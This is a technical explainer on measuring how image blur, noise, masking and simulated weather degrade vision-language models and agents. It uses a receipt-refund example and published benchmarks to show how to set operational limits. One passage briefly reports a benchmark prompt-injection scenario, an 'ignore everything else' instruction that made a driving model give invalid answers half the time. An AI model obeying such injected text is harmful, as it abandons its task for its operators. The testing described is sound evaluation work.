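Testers can base their values on real conditions. If a phone drifts sideways at 10 mm per second during an exposure of 1/20 of a second, each point on the receipt smears by 0.5 mm. If digits 3 mm tall are 40 pixels tall in the image, the smear is about 7 pixels long.

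Testers usually apply a perturbation at several strengths, a practice that goes back to ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019 for image classifiers. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) adapted it to vision-language models. It applied 42 perturbations at three strengths and seven others, such as flipping the image, at a single strength, which gave 133 altered versions of each test.

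The names of the levels were a poor guide to difficulty. On MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about pictures, the strongest reduction in brightness lowered nine models' scores by an average of 1.6 percentage points. The weakest level of "glass blur", which scrambles nearby pixels as frosted glass does, lowered them by 8.1 points, more than stronger glass blur did. Saxena and colleagues argue that chance can't explain such reversals because they fixed the random settings for every image. Fixing the settings makes a result repeatable, but another sample of questions could still produce a different order. The reversal might also come from how they defined the three levels, so a tester who gets a similar result should look at the altered images before drawing conclusions about the model.

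The models performed fairly well under noise and compression. This is only weak evidence that they would work for the retailer, because questions about general pictures rarely depend on reading one faint digit.

Upsampling, which recalculates an image at a larger size, caused the largest loss, up to 34 points. Saxena and colleagues suspect that the recalculated pixels disrupt the small patches in which these models process images. But enlarging an image doesn't normally remove detail, so it is also worth checking what the rest of the software does with the larger file.

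### What preprocessing does to the letters

The system under test includes every processing step between the camera and the model. If the software reduces a photograph from 4,000 by 3,000 pixels to 1,000 pixels wide, printed letters that were 40 pixels tall shrink to 10, below the refund agent's minimum of 12. Cropping before the reduction keeps the letters larger, as in the earlier resizing example, and so does cutting the photograph into tiles. The token counts below use the 28-pixel blocks from Anthropic's rule.

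| Processing | Letter height at the model | Visual tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the whole photograph to 1,000 pixels wide | 10 pixels | 972 |
| Crop to half the width and height, then reduce to 1,000 pixels wide | 20 pixels | 972 |
| Cut into 12 tiles of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels | 40 pixels | 15,552 |

Tiling keeps the letters large but uses 16 times as many tokens, and a tile edge can cut through the total. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) suggests that tiling at several scales may partly compensate for blur, while models with a fixed input size may lose fine detail more easily. This is a hypothesis, since the models also differ in size and numerical precision.

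A blur or noise perturbation is weaker if the tester applies it before reducing the image than after. When a photograph is reduced to a quarter of its width and height, a blur of σ = 4 pixels in the original shrinks to about σ = 1, and a 10-pixel letter in the reduced image may remain legible. The same σ = 4 blur applied after the reduction smears the letters into one another. Noise added before the reduction also weakens, because the reduction can average 16 pixels into one, which divides the standard deviation of independent noise by √16 = 4.

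The tester should therefore add each fault at the stage where it would occur in use. For the refund agent, this means adding blur and noise first, then compressing the file as the app does, and finally resizing it. Saving the image exactly as the model receives it makes failures much easier to explain. (Resizing can also reveal hidden text to the model, which is a matter of security more than image quality.)

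Noise can also make a badly blurred photograph pass the app's sharpness check. The refund agent's domain classes a photograph as sharp if the variance of its Laplacian is at least 300. In the common version of this filter, which compares a pixel with its four nearest neighbours, independent noise with standard deviation s adds about 20s² to the variance. Noise with a standard deviation of 4, measured at the size the app checks, therefore adds about 20 × 16 = 320, which exceeds the threshold on its own. The retailer should test blur and noise together, and could smooth the image slightly before measuring its sharpness.

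### Missing and noisy parts of a screen

*OS-SPEAR* (Wu, Hua and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 agents that operate phones and computers. For each of 1,000 Android screenshots, the agent had to choose the next action, such as tapping the right button. The visual tests masked (blacked out) parts of the screen outside the target, cropped the screenshot around the target ("zoom-in"), or added Gaussian noise at three strengths labelled 30%, 50% and 70%. Masking and cropping left the target intact. The table shows the average success rate of all 22 agents and the individual rates of six of them, in per cent.

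| Agent | No change | Parts blacked out | Cropped | 70% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 22 | 58.7 | 52.0 | 54.6 | 55.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 60.0 | 46.2 | 53.3 | 54.9 |
| UI-TARS-72B-SFT | 56.9 | 44.9 | 52.3 | 53.6 |
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | 62.5 | 50.5 | 51.4 | 62.6 |
| UI-Venus-1.5-8B | 68.4 | 61.6 | 59.6 | 65.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 67.4 | 56.6 | 65.4 | 59.4 |
| GLM-4.5V | 58.0 | 57.2 | 56.6 | 58.0 |

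Blacking out parts of the screen did the most harm on average, with losses from 0.8 points for GLM-4.5V to 13.8 for Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Wu and colleagues conclude that agents rely heavily on seeing a complete screen. But some of the loss may occur because a black box hides something the task requires, such as a page heading or a field the user has already filled in. Asking people to attempt the same tasks on the blacked-out screens would show how many were still solvable.

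Despite its name, the zoom test is a weak test of low resolution. Cropping removes context, and it can make the remaining letters larger if the software scales the crop back up. Two of the 22 agents did slightly better on cropped screenshots.

Noise had a smaller effect, lowering the average by only about 3 points at the strongest setting. Noise is also unlikely in a screenshot, so the developer of a screen-reading agent would learn more from changing the screen scaling or compressing the image as remote-desktop software does. Small differences between agents could be due to chance, since a success rate near 60% on 1,000 screenshots has a 95% margin of error of about 3 points.

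Adding unhelpful text to the prompt lowered success more than any of the image changes. When Wu and colleagues added step-by-step instructions for an unrelated task, average success fell to 47.7%. Their comparison covers only models built or trained to operate devices, not general models such as GPT-5, so it doesn't show how the strongest commercial models would perform.

### Corrupted camera images in driving

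*RoboDriveVLM* (Liao, Qi and colleagues, 2025) tested driving systems by giving them recorded camera images and asking them to predict the car's path over the next three seconds. Its benchmark, RoboDriveBench, has 11 scenarios. Six alter the sensor data to imitate darkness, excessive brightness, snow, fog, rain or motion blur, each at three levels of severity. The other five alter the text prompt. Each scenario contains 5,689 frames from 250 driving scenes. The paper reports 64,559 trajectory cases in total, although 11 × 5,689 is 62,579.

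The systems' results differed under motion blur. UniAD and VAD don't use language. The other systems are built on the same VLM, and Liao and colleagues reconstructed two of them, DriveVLM and OpenEMMA.

| System | Path error, clean (m) | Path error, blurred (m) | Collisions, clean (%) | Collisions, blurred (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.66 | 1.18 | 0.13 | 1.18 |
| VAD-Base | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.22 | 0.62 |
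| DriveVLM | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| OpenEMMA | 0.95 | 1.09 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| RoboDriveVLM, cameras only | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| RoboDriveVLM with lidar and radar | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.16 |

UniAD's collision rate rose ninefold. The paper's text attributes this to extreme weather, but the number is in the table's motion blur column. RoboDriveVLM was the most accurate system, and adding lidar and radar made it less dependent on the cameras.

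Relative scores can make a poor system look robust. OpenEMMA's collision rate under blur was 93% of its rate on clean images, compared with 109% for RoboDriveVLM with all its sensors. Yet OpenEMMA collided more than three times as often as RoboDriveVLM, because it was already the worst system on clean images. A test report should give the absolute rates as well.

Averaging over severity levels can also hide a sudden failure. The full RoboDriveVLM system had a path error of 0.39 m in mild darkness, 0.40 m in moderate darkness and 0.91 m in severe darkness. A developer who saw only the average of 0.57 m would not know that the error more than doubles between moderate and severe darkness.

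Another problem is how to count answers that contain no usable path. An ordinary average leaves them out, so Liao and colleagues multiply the relative error by a penalty:

MCL2 = (average error when corrupted ÷ average error when clean) × (1 + invalid answers ÷ all answers)

One scenario added an instruction to the text prompt telling the model to ignore everything else. RoboDriveVLM then gave 2,916 invalid answers, or 51% of the total, while its average error stayed at 0.40 m. The penalty for invalid answers raised its score to only 151% of that error, the same as if every path had been valid but the error about 50% larger. Having no path half of the time is much worse for a car than that increase in error, so the share of invalid answers needs its own column. For the refund agent, that column would show how often it asked for a new photograph or returned no total.

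Liao and colleagues also tested a version that adapts to the test conditions. It reduced the collision rate in darkness from 0.25% to 0.19%, but only after they had adjusted the model on 32 samples of test data. The improvement may not hold for a vehicle that enters a dark tunnel before its model has adapted.

### The blank-image control

If blur hardly changes a model's accuracy, the model may be good at reading blurred images, or it may be able to answer the questions without the image. A tester can find out which by asking the same questions with a black image or no image.

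In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) included this control in DriveBench, their set of driving questions. They tested 12 VLMs on clean images, 15 kinds of corrupted image and completely black images. The following comparison gives accuracy in per cent on questions that asked how an object was moving and offered three answers.

| Model | Clean image | Black image |
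|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 59.5 |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5 | 58.5 |
| Qwen2-VL, 7 billion parameters | 59.0 | 56.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13 billion parameters | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0 | 34.5 |
| Qwen2-VL, 72 billion parameters | 60.0 | 23.5 |

"Going ahead" was the correct answer to half of the questions, so a program that always gave this answer would score 50%. LLaVA-1.5 apparently did this, and its accuracy stayed at 50% under every kind of corruption. Someone who saw only the blur results would mistake this for perfect robustness. People scored 93.3% on clean images and did markedly worse on corrupted ones.

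The wording of the questions gave the models further clues. Each question identified the object by its camera and coordinates, and an object's position in the image makes some directions of travel more likely. In a supplementary experiment, Xie and colleagues removed the coordinates and marked the object with a red box in the image instead. The smaller Qwen2-VL model's accuracy with a black image then fell from 56.5% to 50%, the score a model would get by always answering "going ahead".

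The most extreme result came from DriveLM-Agent, which was trained on an earlier set of questions with even more "going ahead" answers. It scored about 96% on that set with images, and still scored more than 90% when Xie and colleagues set all its internal visual features to zero. With black pixels as input, it scored only about 65%. A model may react to a black image in ways that lower its score, so this control can underestimate how well the model guesses. The larger Qwen2-VL model's 23.5% is below the 33% expected from random choice. It may have declined to answer some questions, which would be a sensible response to a black image but counts as an error here.

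Most of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores don't describe current ones. The control works equally well on newer models, and a little algebra shows why it matters. Suppose a model reads the answer from the image with probability r and otherwise guesses correctly with probability g. Its accuracy is

A = r + (1 − r) × g.

Suppose blur reduces r, the probability that the model can read the image, from 0.9 to 0.3. If the model almost never guesses correctly when it can't read the image (g = 0.02), accuracy falls from 90% to 31% and the problem is obvious. If it usually guesses correctly (g = 0.9), accuracy falls only from 99% to 93%, and the model might pass the test despite losing two-thirds of its ability to read the image.

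Saxena and colleagues correct for this by dividing the loss of accuracy by the benefit of having an image at all:

relative corruption error = (A_clean − A_corrupted) ÷ (A_clean − A_blank)

In the example with g = 0.9, this gives (0.99 − 0.93) ÷ (0.99 − 0.90) = 67%, the share of reading ability that the model lost. The other example also gives 67%. The measure becomes unstable when images help very little. On MMMU-Pro, a set of harder questions, Qwen3-VL-4B scored only 7.1 points higher with the images than without them, and its average relative error was −6.8%, as if damaging the images had helped.

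Reprinted receipts with changed totals show whether the refund agent reads a clear photograph, but it may start guessing only when the print is hard to read. As a blank-image control, the retailer can send a message asking for a £14.20 refund with a photograph of blank till paper. The agent should approve nothing. The retailer can learn more by sending the same message with a real receipt for £11.70 at increasing levels of blur. At first the agent should report £11.70 and detect the mismatch. As the print becomes illegible, it should ask for a new photograph. If it starts reporting £14.20 instead, it is guessing from the message rather than reading the receipt. A blur test with matching amounts would have counted those guesses as correct.

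Models may not mention that an image is corrupted unless the prompt does. When Xie and colleagues named the corruption in the question, most models became less accurate, with LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy falling by about 20 points. Some models replied that they could not determine the answer, though without the hint they had often given a plausible answer to the same kind of image.

### Single answers and whole tasks

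All these tests score one answer or one action at a time, whereas a working agent may take several steps and have a chance to correct its mistakes. Wu and colleagues also scored 696 complete tasks, averaging 9.5 steps each. AgentCPM-GUI-8B chose the right action in 84.1% of steps but got every step right in only 25.7% of tasks. If errors were independent, it would get every step right in a task of average length about 0.841^9.5 ≈ 19% of the time.

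An agent that gets more single steps right can still succeed on fewer whole tasks. OS-Atlas-Pro-7B got 63.0% of steps right and succeeded on 11.3% of tasks, while Qwen3-VL-4B got 53.1% of steps right and succeeded on 11.9%. According to Wu and colleagues, agents like OS-Atlas tend to fail at critical steps, for instance by declaring a task finished too early.

These tasks used recorded screenshots, so an agent could not go back after a wrong tap or face its consequences. RoboDriveBench also used recorded driving frames. No published test appears to measure how often a screen-reading or document-reading agent recovers from a blurred image by zooming in or asking for another.

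Suppose that, with soft-focus photographs, the refund agent reads 80% of totals correctly, misreads 5% and asks for a new photograph for the other 15%. A test that counts only its first response would score it at 80%. If the agent performs equally well on the second photographs, it eventually reads 80% + 15% × 80% = 92% of totals correctly. Misreadings rise slightly, to 5% + 15% × 5% = 5.75%, and the remaining 2.25% go to a clerk. Asking again helps only when the agent notices that it cannot read the photograph. It helps less if the same cause, such as a customer's tremor, also spoils the second photograph.

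An early misreading can also spread to later steps. If the agent reads the receipt number 4813 as 4818, it may look up another customer's purchase, find a different total there and decide that its own correct reading of the total was wrong. Liao and colleagues argue that reasoning in several stages lets errors build up this way, and blame it for the weaker results of DriveVLM and OpenEMMA. Their data are mixed. Compared with the camera-only RoboDriveVLM, which answers in fewer stages, DriveVLM's path error rose proportionally less in five of the six sensor scenarios, but its collisions rose proportionally more in five of the six. They also trained their version of DriveVLM only on its final planning stage, which could explain some of its errors.

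The retailer should therefore run the blurred photographs through the whole refund process, using a copy of the purchase records and no real money. For each case, it can record the agent's first reading, any request for another photograph, the purchase the agent looked up and the amount it approved. If the agent misread the photograph at first but still gave the correct refund, a later check worked. A wrong refund after a correct first reading points to a fault that a test of reading alone would miss.

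## Turning test results into stated limits

After running blurred photographs through the whole refund process, the retailer knows how often the agent paid the wrong amount at each blur level. The operational design domain needs a single number, such as a minimum sharpness. To get that number from the counts, the retailer has to choose a failure measure, set a degradation budget, plot failures against blur level, find the safe threshold, estimate its uncertainty, and state the limit in terms that software can check.

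### From test counts to a limit

For an agent that pays out money, wrong refunds are a better measure of failure than wrong readings, because a later check may catch a misread total. Requests for a new photograph do less harm, so the retailer should count them separately.

The degradation budget is the largest loss of performance, relative to clean conditions, that the retailer accepts. For example, it might accept two more wrong refunds per 100 photographs than it gets with clean ones. The retailer should set the budget before it sees the results, because afterwards it may be tempted to pick one that the agent already meets.

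In the invented results below, the retailer photographed 600 receipts and added four strengths of blur to each photograph.

| Blur, σ in pixels | Wrong refunds out of 600 | Failure rate (%) | 95% upper bound (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 8 | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 12 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 17 | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| 4 | 54 | 9.0 | 11.2 |

The clean failure rate is 1.0%, so the budget allows up to 3.0%. The safe threshold, meaning the strongest tested perturbation within the budget, appears to be σ = 3. But 17 is a small count, and another 600 receipts could easily produce more failures. If the true failure rate were above the upper bound in the last column, a result this good would occur less than 5% of the time. A cautious retailer would require the upper bound to stay below 3.0%, which lowers the limit to σ = 1. More testing could raise it again. With 2,400 receipts and the same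 2.0% failure rate at σ = 2, the upper bound would be about 2.5%. (The clean failure rate is uncertain too, so a stricter analysis would look at the change on each receipt.)

Nobody knows the σ of a customer's photograph, so the retailer still has to convert the limit into something it can measure. It can compute the sharpness score of every test image and choose a minimum score that rejects nearly all images with more blur than σ = 1. Because the score also depends on how much print is on the receipt, this minimum will also reject some acceptable photographs.

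### Noise limits for a driving model

Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), in *When and How Severely*, followed a similar procedure with Alpamayo R1, a 10-billion-parameter vision-language-action model for driving. Both work at NVIDIA, which developed the model. For each of 1,996 recorded driving clips, the model predicted the car's position at 64 moments over the next 6.4 seconds and wrote a short explanation, for example that it was slowing down because the vehicle ahead was braking.

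They ran each of the 1,996 clips unchanged, then once with each of eight perturbations: Gaussian noise at four strengths (standard deviation σ = 10, 30, 50 and 70), darker images, brighter images, light fog and heavy fog. This gave 15,968 perturbed runs.

Their failure measure was the average distance between the predicted and actual positions, and their degradation budget was 15%. The noise limit for a group of clips was therefore the highest tested σ at which

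E(σ) < 1.15 × E(clean),

where E is the average error for the group. The overall curve comes from an earlier paper on the same clips, Priyadershi and Frtunikj's *Lost in Fog* (2026).

| Noise, σ | Average error (m) | 95% interval (m) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | – |
| 10 | 2.01 | 1.93 to 2.10 |
| 30 | 2.07 | 1.98 to 2.15 |
| 50 | 2.16 | 2.07 to 2.24 |
| 70 | 2.30 | 2.21 to 2.40 |

The budget allows an error of up to 2.30 m. The error reached 2.30 m at σ = 70, so the overall limit is σ = 50. Priyadershi and Frtunikj then calculated separate limits for seven kinds of driving situation, which covered 1,558 of the clips.

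| Situation | Clips | Clean error (m) | Noise limit, σ | 95% interval for the limit | Severe share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudging right, as around a parked vehicle | 7 | 1.94 | 30 | 30 to 70 | 13.6 |
| Lane keeping | 213 | 1.31 | 50 | 10 to 70 | 2.9 |
| Following a vehicle | 475 | 1.75 | 50 | 30 to 70 | 3.0 |
| Passing | 177 | 1.54 | 70 | 30 to 70 | 3.3 |
| Turning right | 40 | 3.11 | 70 | 50 to 70 | 6.8 |
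| Stop signals | 302 | 2.47 | 70 | 50 to 70 | 11.8 |
| Intersections | 344 | 2.12 | 70 | 50 to 70 | 8.8 |

Four of the six situations with at least 30 clips stayed within the budget at the strongest noise. Priyadershi and Frtunikj conclude that a single limit of 50 is needlessly strict for those four and may be too loose for nudging around a parked vehicle. They argue that the precision a manoeuvre demands matters more than the scene's complexity. A traffic light has high contrast and stays visible through heavy noise, while passing close to a parked vehicle requires the model to locate the lane edge to within centimetres.

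### Severity bands

The last column of the table shows how far the predicted path moved, but only for the 5,443 runs in which the perturbation changed the model's explanation. Priyadershi and Frtunikj found that the path in those runs moved 21.8 m on average from the one predicted on the clean clip, compared with 4.1 m when the explanation stayed the same. The movement was about the same whether the explanation changed completely or only in part.

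They fitted a Gaussian mixture model, which describes a distribution as a sum of bell curves, to these distances. Six curves scored best on a standard criterion that balances goodness of fit against the number of curves, so they divided the runs into six severity bands and treated the top two as severe.

These distances are totals over the whole path. They cannot be averages per position, because the clean and perturbed predictions were each only about 2 m from the actual path on average, which puts them at most about 4 m apart, while the mean distance over all 15,968 runs was about 10 m. The usual formula for such a total is

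D = √(d₁² + d₂² + … + d₆₄²),

where d₁ to d₆₄ are the distances between the two predictions at each position. If the path is off by the same amount everywhere, that amount is D/√64, or D/8. The last column below uses this conversion.

| Band | Mean distance D (m) | Share of runs (%) | Equivalent constant offset (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.3 | 35 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 16.0 | 31 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 29.4 | 17 | 3.7 |
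| 3 | 47.2 | 11 | 5.9 |
| 4 | 76.0 | 4 | 9.5 |
| 5 | 124.2 | 1 | 15.5 |

Perturbations that move the path by similar distances on average can differ in how often they produce severe runs. The strongest noise moved the path by 23.3 m on average and brightening moved it by 21.0 m, but 7.5% of the noise runs were severe, compared with 4.9% of the brightening runs.

Stop signals had a higher noise limit than lane keeping, yet 11.8% of their changed runs were severe, compared with 2.9% for lane keeping. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest this is because an error at a stop signal tends to switch the decision between stopping and going, whereas an error in lane keeping produces a small drift. In the formula, if the model predicts that a waiting car will drive off at 4 m/s, D is about 120 m, close to the mean of the highest band. A constant sideways error of half a metre gives D = 4 m, in the lowest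 band.

The bands measure movement, not harm. Half a metre can be enough to hit a parked car, and driving off slowly may be harmless if the road is clear. Priyadershi and Frtunikj call the bands a proxy because they had no data on collisions or broken traffic rules. Each run is also compared with the clean prediction, so a run in which noise improved a bad prediction could count as severe.

The severe shares are easy to misread because they are calculated only from runs in which the explanation changed. At stop signals, the explanation changed in 602 of 2,416 perturbed runs, and about 71 of those changes were severe, or 2.9% of all runs. For lane keeping, it changed in 450 of 1,704 runs, and 13 of those changes were severe, or 0.8% of all runs. The severe rate across all runs is still almost four times as high at stop signals. But explanations changed in about a quarter of runs in both situations,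 which gives little support to the suggestion that failures are rarer at stop signals. The shares also combine all eight perturbations, while the limits concern only noise, so an engineer cannot tell from them how severe the failures are at σ = 50.

For the refund agent, the amount overpaid is a natural measure of severity. Two lighting bands may each have 2% wrong refunds, but the failures are much more severe in a band where the typical error is £20 than in one where it is 10p.

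### How firm the noise limits are

The finding that stop signals tolerate more noise than lane keeping depends on using a relative budget. A 15% budget allows 0.37 m of added error for stop signals but 0.20 m for lane keeping, because the model was already less accurate at stop signals. In *Lost in Fog*, error at stop signals rose by up to 0.36 m, more than in any other situation with at least 100 clips. If that increase came from the strongest noise, it was just within the 15% budget but would have exceeded a uniform budget of 0.30 m. Developers who use a relative budget should therefore also state it in metres.

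The uncertainty intervals come from bootstrap resampling, which redraws the clips at random, allowing repeats, and recalculates the limit 10,000 times. For lane keeping, the interval runs from 10 to 70, the whole tested range. The limit came out at 70 in only 56.2% of resamples for stop signals and 58.0% for intersections. Every interval includes 50, so the data do not firmly separate any situation from the overall limit. The limit for right turns reached 70 in 97.5% of resamples, but the average error there fell when noise was added, which Priyadershi and Frtunikj attribute to the small sample of 40 clips.

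The overall limit is just as sensitive to small changes in error. In a recalculation using only the 1,558 classified clips, the error at σ = 70 was 2.214 m and the budget allowed 2.209 m, so the overall limit is 50 instead of 70 because of half a centimetre. A separate experiment in *Lost in Fog*, on the effect of generating explanations, gives errors of 2.01 m on clean clips and 2.23 m at σ = 70. That 11% increase would put the overall limit at 70, the same as in the four looser situations.

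Because no test went beyond σ = 70, a limit of 70 means only that the model had not exceeded the budget by then. Extrapolating from the straight line that *Lost in Fog* fits to the four noise levels would probably underestimate the error beyond 70. The line rises by 0.0048 m per unit of σ and reaches 2.30 m at about σ = 74, but the measured error reached 2.30 m at σ = 70 because it rose faster with each step (by 0.06, 0.09 and 0.14 m).

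The entry for nudging right is a pilot result, as Priyadershi and Frtunikj acknowledge. It comes from seven clips, and its severe share of 13.6% is three runs out of 22.

The average error can also understate failure in a car. Between σ = 10 and σ = 70, it rose by only 0.29 m, while the share of paths that moved by more than 5 m in total rose from 18.8% to 70.6%. *Lost in Fog* describes such a movement as enough to leave several lanes at motorway speed, but by the conversion above it can be a constant offset of about 0.6 m. The rise in the share of paths still shows that the model's predictions changed far more than the average error suggests. Because the model never drove a car, the study cannot show whether it would have corrected an early mistake or made it worse.

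These problems weaken the individual limits more than the case for reporting severity next to a limit. An engineer could copy the format for another system but should not reuse the numbers.

### Weather thresholds for object detectors

A limit can also be based on the point at which a model first fails on each image. Pettersen and Zhu (2026), in *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions*, measured this point for four object detectors, which find and label objects but do not process language. They added fog, rain, snow, shadow, sun flare, brightness or darkness to 100 images (60 from dashcams and 40 from a general collection), increasing the effect from zero to full strength in steps of 2.5%.

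For each image x, they recorded the lowest strength f(x) at which the detector's answer changed. The average first failure coefficient is the mean of these values over n images:

AFFC = (f(x₁) + f(x₂) + … + f(xₙ)) / n

Faster R-CNN had the highest average over the seven conditions, at 71.9%. YOLOv11s scored 43.5%, YOLOv5s 43.0% and Detectron2 39.6%. Faster R-CNN's fog coefficient was 0.70. Pettersen and Zhu call this a "70% fog intensity limit" above which relying on the detector could be dangerous.

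An average failure point is too high to be a safe limit, because many images fail before it. Detectron2's failure points in fog had a standard deviation of 25.1 percentage points. If a detector's failure points were roughly normally distributed with a mean of 70% and a standard deviation of 25 points, 16% of images would have failed by 45% fog and 5% by 29%. A developer who can accept failures on 5% of images would have to set the limit at 29%. Pettersen and Zhu suggest considering the standard deviation along with the average, but the full list of failure points would be more useful, since a developer could use it to find the share of images that fail below any proposed limit.

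Their definition of failure also needs care. An answer counts as a failure if it differs from the detector's answer on the original image, whether or not the original answer was correct. They considered only the best-recognised object in each image, so a detector could stop detecting a pedestrian and still pass because it found a car.

The weather percentages also have no physical meaning yet. Pettersen and Zhu point out that someone would have to match fog strength to visibility in metres and rain strength to millimetres per hour. Their results suggest the simulated weather doesn't increase smoothly. In snow, the confidence of all four detectors dropped sharply at the first 2.5% step and then gradually recovered. In rain, it fell suddenly at about 40% and 60%. Priyadershi and Frtunikj went further with fog, choosing their two levels to approximate visibilities of 500 m and 100 m.

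Testing every strength in turn is slow. A binary search, which repeatedly halves the range, would need far fewer images, but it works only if a detector that fails at one strength also fails at every higher one. Pettersen and Zhu do not know whether this holds. Some blur and weather results improve at higher strengths, which is a reason to keep the slower method.

### How many trials a limit needs

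For rare failures, the number of trials matters more than the shape of the curve. If an agent fails with probability p on each independent trial, its chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who wants to claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1% needs enough trials that an agent with a 1% failure rate would get through all of them less than 5% of the time:

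0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

If an agent completes 299 trials without a failure, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 1%. The same claim requires 473 trials if there is one failure and 628 if there are two. As a rule of thumb, zero failures in n trials put the upper bound on the failure rate at about 3/n.

Making this claim for each of the refund agent's 216 slices takes 216 × 299 = 64,584 trials, which is more than 1,000 hours of photography at one picture a minute. The 95% confidence applies to each slice separately, so if every slice had a failure rate of exactly 1%, about 11 would pass by luck. To be 95% confident about all the slices at once, the retailer would need 833 trials in each, or 179,928 in total.

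A good agent can also fail such a strict test. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.1% has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 299 trials, so about 56 of the 216 slices would need more testing.

The trials also have to be independent. Five photographs of one receipt tell the retailer less than photographs of five receipts, because a faded total will probably cause trouble in all five. A common correction for n trials in groups of m is

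effective trials = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ),

where ρ measures how alike the results within a group are, from 0 to 1. Priyadershi and Frtunikj report a value of 0.35 for how consistently a clip was fragile across the eight perturbations. If the refund agent had the same value, 300 photographs of 60 receipts would be worth about 125 independent trials, and zero failures would support a failure rate below 2.4% instead of 1%.

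### Pooling results across slices

The retailer can run fewer trials by pooling slices, combining their trials to support a broader claim. Each row below assumes independent trials, no failures, and a claim that the failure rate is below 1% with 95% confidence.

| The claim applies to | Trials needed |
|---|---|
| The average over the whole domain | 299 |
| Each value of each dimension, such as dim light | 897 |
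| Each pair of values, such as dim light with soft focus | 2,691 |
| Each slice | 64,584 |

The middle rows need far fewer photographs because one photograph counts towards several claims. A dimension with three values needs 3 × 299 = 897 photographs, and the same photographs can also cover the other dimensions if the retailer spreads them evenly. Two dimensions with three values each have nine pairs of values, which need 9 × 299 = 2,691 photographs.

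A pooled claim describes an average, so the mix of test photographs again has to match what customers send, even within a single value such as dim light. If the test photographs were spread evenly across levels of blur but customers in dim rooms mostly send blurred ones, the figure will be too optimistic.

A good average can also hide a failing slice. Suppose the agent gives wrong refunds on half the photographs in a slice with an exposure of 1%, and on 0.2% of all the others. The average failure rate is

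0.01 × 50% + 0.99 × 0.2% ≈ 0.7%,

which meets a 1% limit. A random sample of 299 photographs would contain only about three from the bad slice, and there is a 22% chance that it would include no failures from that slice at all. Customers who always photograph their receipts in those conditions would get the wrong amount half of the time.

A statistical model can also pool trials by estimating the effect of each condition and using those effects to predict the results for every slice. But conditions can combine unpredictably, as they did in Mallak and Maalouf's driving tests, so the retailer should not rely on these predictions where a failure would be serious.

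The retailer can instead set a looser limit for individual slices. Zero failures in 29 trials support a failure rate below 10%, so a rough check of all 216 slices takes 6,264 photographs. This check would very probably expose a slice where half the refunds are wrong. The 10,800-photograph plan considered earlier tests 50 photographs per slice, and zero failures in a slice would support a failure rate below 5.8% there.

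### Repeated runs

An agent can give different answers to the same photograph, so a single run may misrepresent the agent's behavior. Priyadershi and Frtunikj ran each clip once per condition with a fixed random seed, so their results do not show how much the predictions vary between runs.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured this variation for agents built on 15 language models. The agents attempted 165 general research tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench, some of which involved refunds. Each agent tried every task five times. The researchers set the temperature, which controls random choice in the output, to zero where possible. Results can still vary because of rounding in parallel calculations and the load on the supplier's servers.

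If p̂ is the share of successful runs on a task, the consistency of its outcome is

C = (2p̂ − 1)²

and an agent's score is the average over all tasks. Five successes or five failures give C = 1. Four successes give 0.36, and three give 0.04. In an example from Rabanser and colleagues, a customer-service agent approves the same refund request three times and denies it twice, so two customers in identical circumstances could get different answers.

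An earlier version of the formula gave a task zero unless its runs all succeeded or all failed. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's results page, explains the correction. The corrected formula describes only the observed runs, and with few runs it makes an agent look somewhat more consistent than it is. A task that an agent completes half the time at random should score zero, but over five runs its expected score is 0.2, because the runs sometimes agree by chance.

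Consistency has to be read together with accuracy. On the tracker, the most accurate agent succeeded in 80.0% of runs and had an outcome consistency of 0.85. The least accurate agent succeeded in 16.7% of runs but scored 0.80, because it failed consistently. An agent would score 0.85 if one of five runs differed from the other four on 23% of its tasks, and all five runs agreed on the remaining tasks.

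Two agents with 90% accuracy can therefore pose different problems. If one always succeeds on the same 90% of photographs, the retailer can look for what the other 10% have in common and exclude photographs with that feature from the domain. If the other agent has a 10% chance of failing on any photograph, the retailer has no such group to exclude, and the agent gets all five runs right on only about 59% of photographs (0.9⁵). A customer who resubmits a photograph until the agent makes a favourable mistake would also succeed more often with the second agent.

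Rabanser and colleagues' main finding is that reliability improved much more slowly than accuracy over 24 months of model releases, with moderate gains on the airline tasks and hardly any on GAIA. Agents tended to choose similar actions from run to run but in a different order. Most handled faults such as timeouts well, but rewording an instruction affected some models much more than others. Models became better at estimating how often they succeed overall, but not consistently better at predicting which tasks they would fail. The most common rule violations in the airline tasks were wrong charges and refunds.

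The newest models in the study date from spring 2026, so its results don't cover later ones. The study also changed instructions and tools, not images, but its method is easy to apply to images. The retailer could submit 60 photographs near the proposed blur limit five times each, since the agent's answers are most likely to vary where the print is only just legible. These runs would show how much the answers vary, but they would not count as 300 independent trials.

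### What to ask about a claimed limit

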